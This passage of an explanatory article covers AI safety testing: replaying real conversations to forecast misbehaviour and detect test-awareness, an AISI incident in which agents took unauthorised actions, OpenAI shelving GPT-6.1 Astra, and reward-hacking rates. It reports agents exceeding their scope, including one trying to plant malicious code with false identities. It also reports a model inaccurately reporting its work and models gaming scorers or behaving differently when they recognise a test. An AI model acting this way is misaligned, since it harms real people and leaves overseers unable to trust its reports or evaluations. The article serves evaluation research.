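To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the mix of conversations were now the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come mainly from the replay system. That difference explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the version that served users, and says it has since corrected this. The Remote Agent's test rig had also differed from the spacecraft in a small detail, the file of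 asteroid targets.

### Tests that look like ordinary work

Because the conversations are real, a model has few reasons to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
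| The reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

The first row shows that conventional tests are easy to recognise. The detector often relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file with a typical test name. Replay removed most of these clues without anyone having to identify them.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change the environment they work in. If an agent edits a file, its next command must run on the edited version. Once the new agent acts differently from the old one, a recording of the old agent's work can't provide the right results. Hobbs and colleagues raised the same objection to replaying spacecraft data. But connecting an unreleased agent to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

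Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tool responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the program files from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They developed the method with about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the additional material and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

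The judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model may notice more. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models may recognise an environment as artificial even if the previous generation found it realistic, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation built on real conversations. Developers would therefore have to repeat the realism check for every new model.

Replay also predicts behaviour only for the kinds of use in the sample. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. If a new model can do things its predecessor could not, users will give it tasks that do not appear in old conversations. The method replaces only one reply, so it can miss a failure that develops as the user and the new model respond to each other.

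Replay is also poor at catching rare disasters, since a replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Developers could combine replay with methods for forecasting rare outputs, but those methods also need examples of the dangerous situations.

Because outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to show roughly which misbehaviours are common in chat, but they did not test whether public data would work for agents.

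### 122 runs with access to the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents real internet access in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents attempt cybersecurity challenges. It ran seven models, 122 times in total, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

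In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it wrote that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people's vigilance.

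The results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way in another setting. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. However, agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

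Simon Willison, a software developer, was not at all surprised by the attacks, given the open internet access and the missing filters. He has a point about the setup, and AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. But the institute had used similar settings with earlier models and had not anticipated anything this severe. It had judged the risk acceptable for those models and did not reconsider soon enough as newer ones became more capable.

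AISI could not establish whether the agents thought the people they contacted were real. If the agents believed it was all an exercise, they might be more careful in ordinary work. But an agent that mistakes real people for part of an exercise can still harm them, and a developer can't rely on it to tell the difference.

Nobody had designed the runs to look for this behaviour. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. The institute has since decided to monitor such tests as they run, restrict internet access more closely, and check that each task has a legitimate solution.

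### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Two months later, tests led OpenAI not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company announced the decision on 28 September 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

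The two cases differ in what the testers were looking for and in what they could do with the answer.

| | AISI's runs | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare two cybersecurity test environments | Decide whether the model was safe enough to release |
| How testers found the problem | Security staff noticed unusual traffic | The model did worse than its predecessor in safety evaluations |
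| Published evidence | Number of runs and actions, with an account of the causes | A general description, without failure rates |
| Result | New rules for running tests | No public release |

OpenAI could compare two models on the same tests and see that the newer one was worse, so its decision did not require an exact forecast of how often the model would fail in use. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the newer model did worse in two evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how large the decline was or whether the model's awareness of being tested affected it.

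The study of warnings showed that a model can do worse in a test than in real work, so OpenAI may have held back a model that would have behaved acceptably. That mistake would delay a release, while the opposite mistake would give users an unreliable agent. OpenAI also had reason for caution beyond the test results, because Free Press Journal and others had already reported several incidents with its agents, including a breach of the developer platform Hugging Face.

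Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model with this problem was also less likely than before to leave a task unfinished. A test that scores only completed tasks would therefore have shown the model as an improvement. The long-running model had earlier shown the same strengths and faults. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope.

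UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by December, did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 was among the models close behind. Fable 5.2 is also the model whose cheating fell from 34% to 7% when one sentence told it about a benchmark. To learn how much of a low score comes from recognising the test, Gray Swan would have to run its scenarios with and without such a sentence, and include some that the models take for ordinary work.
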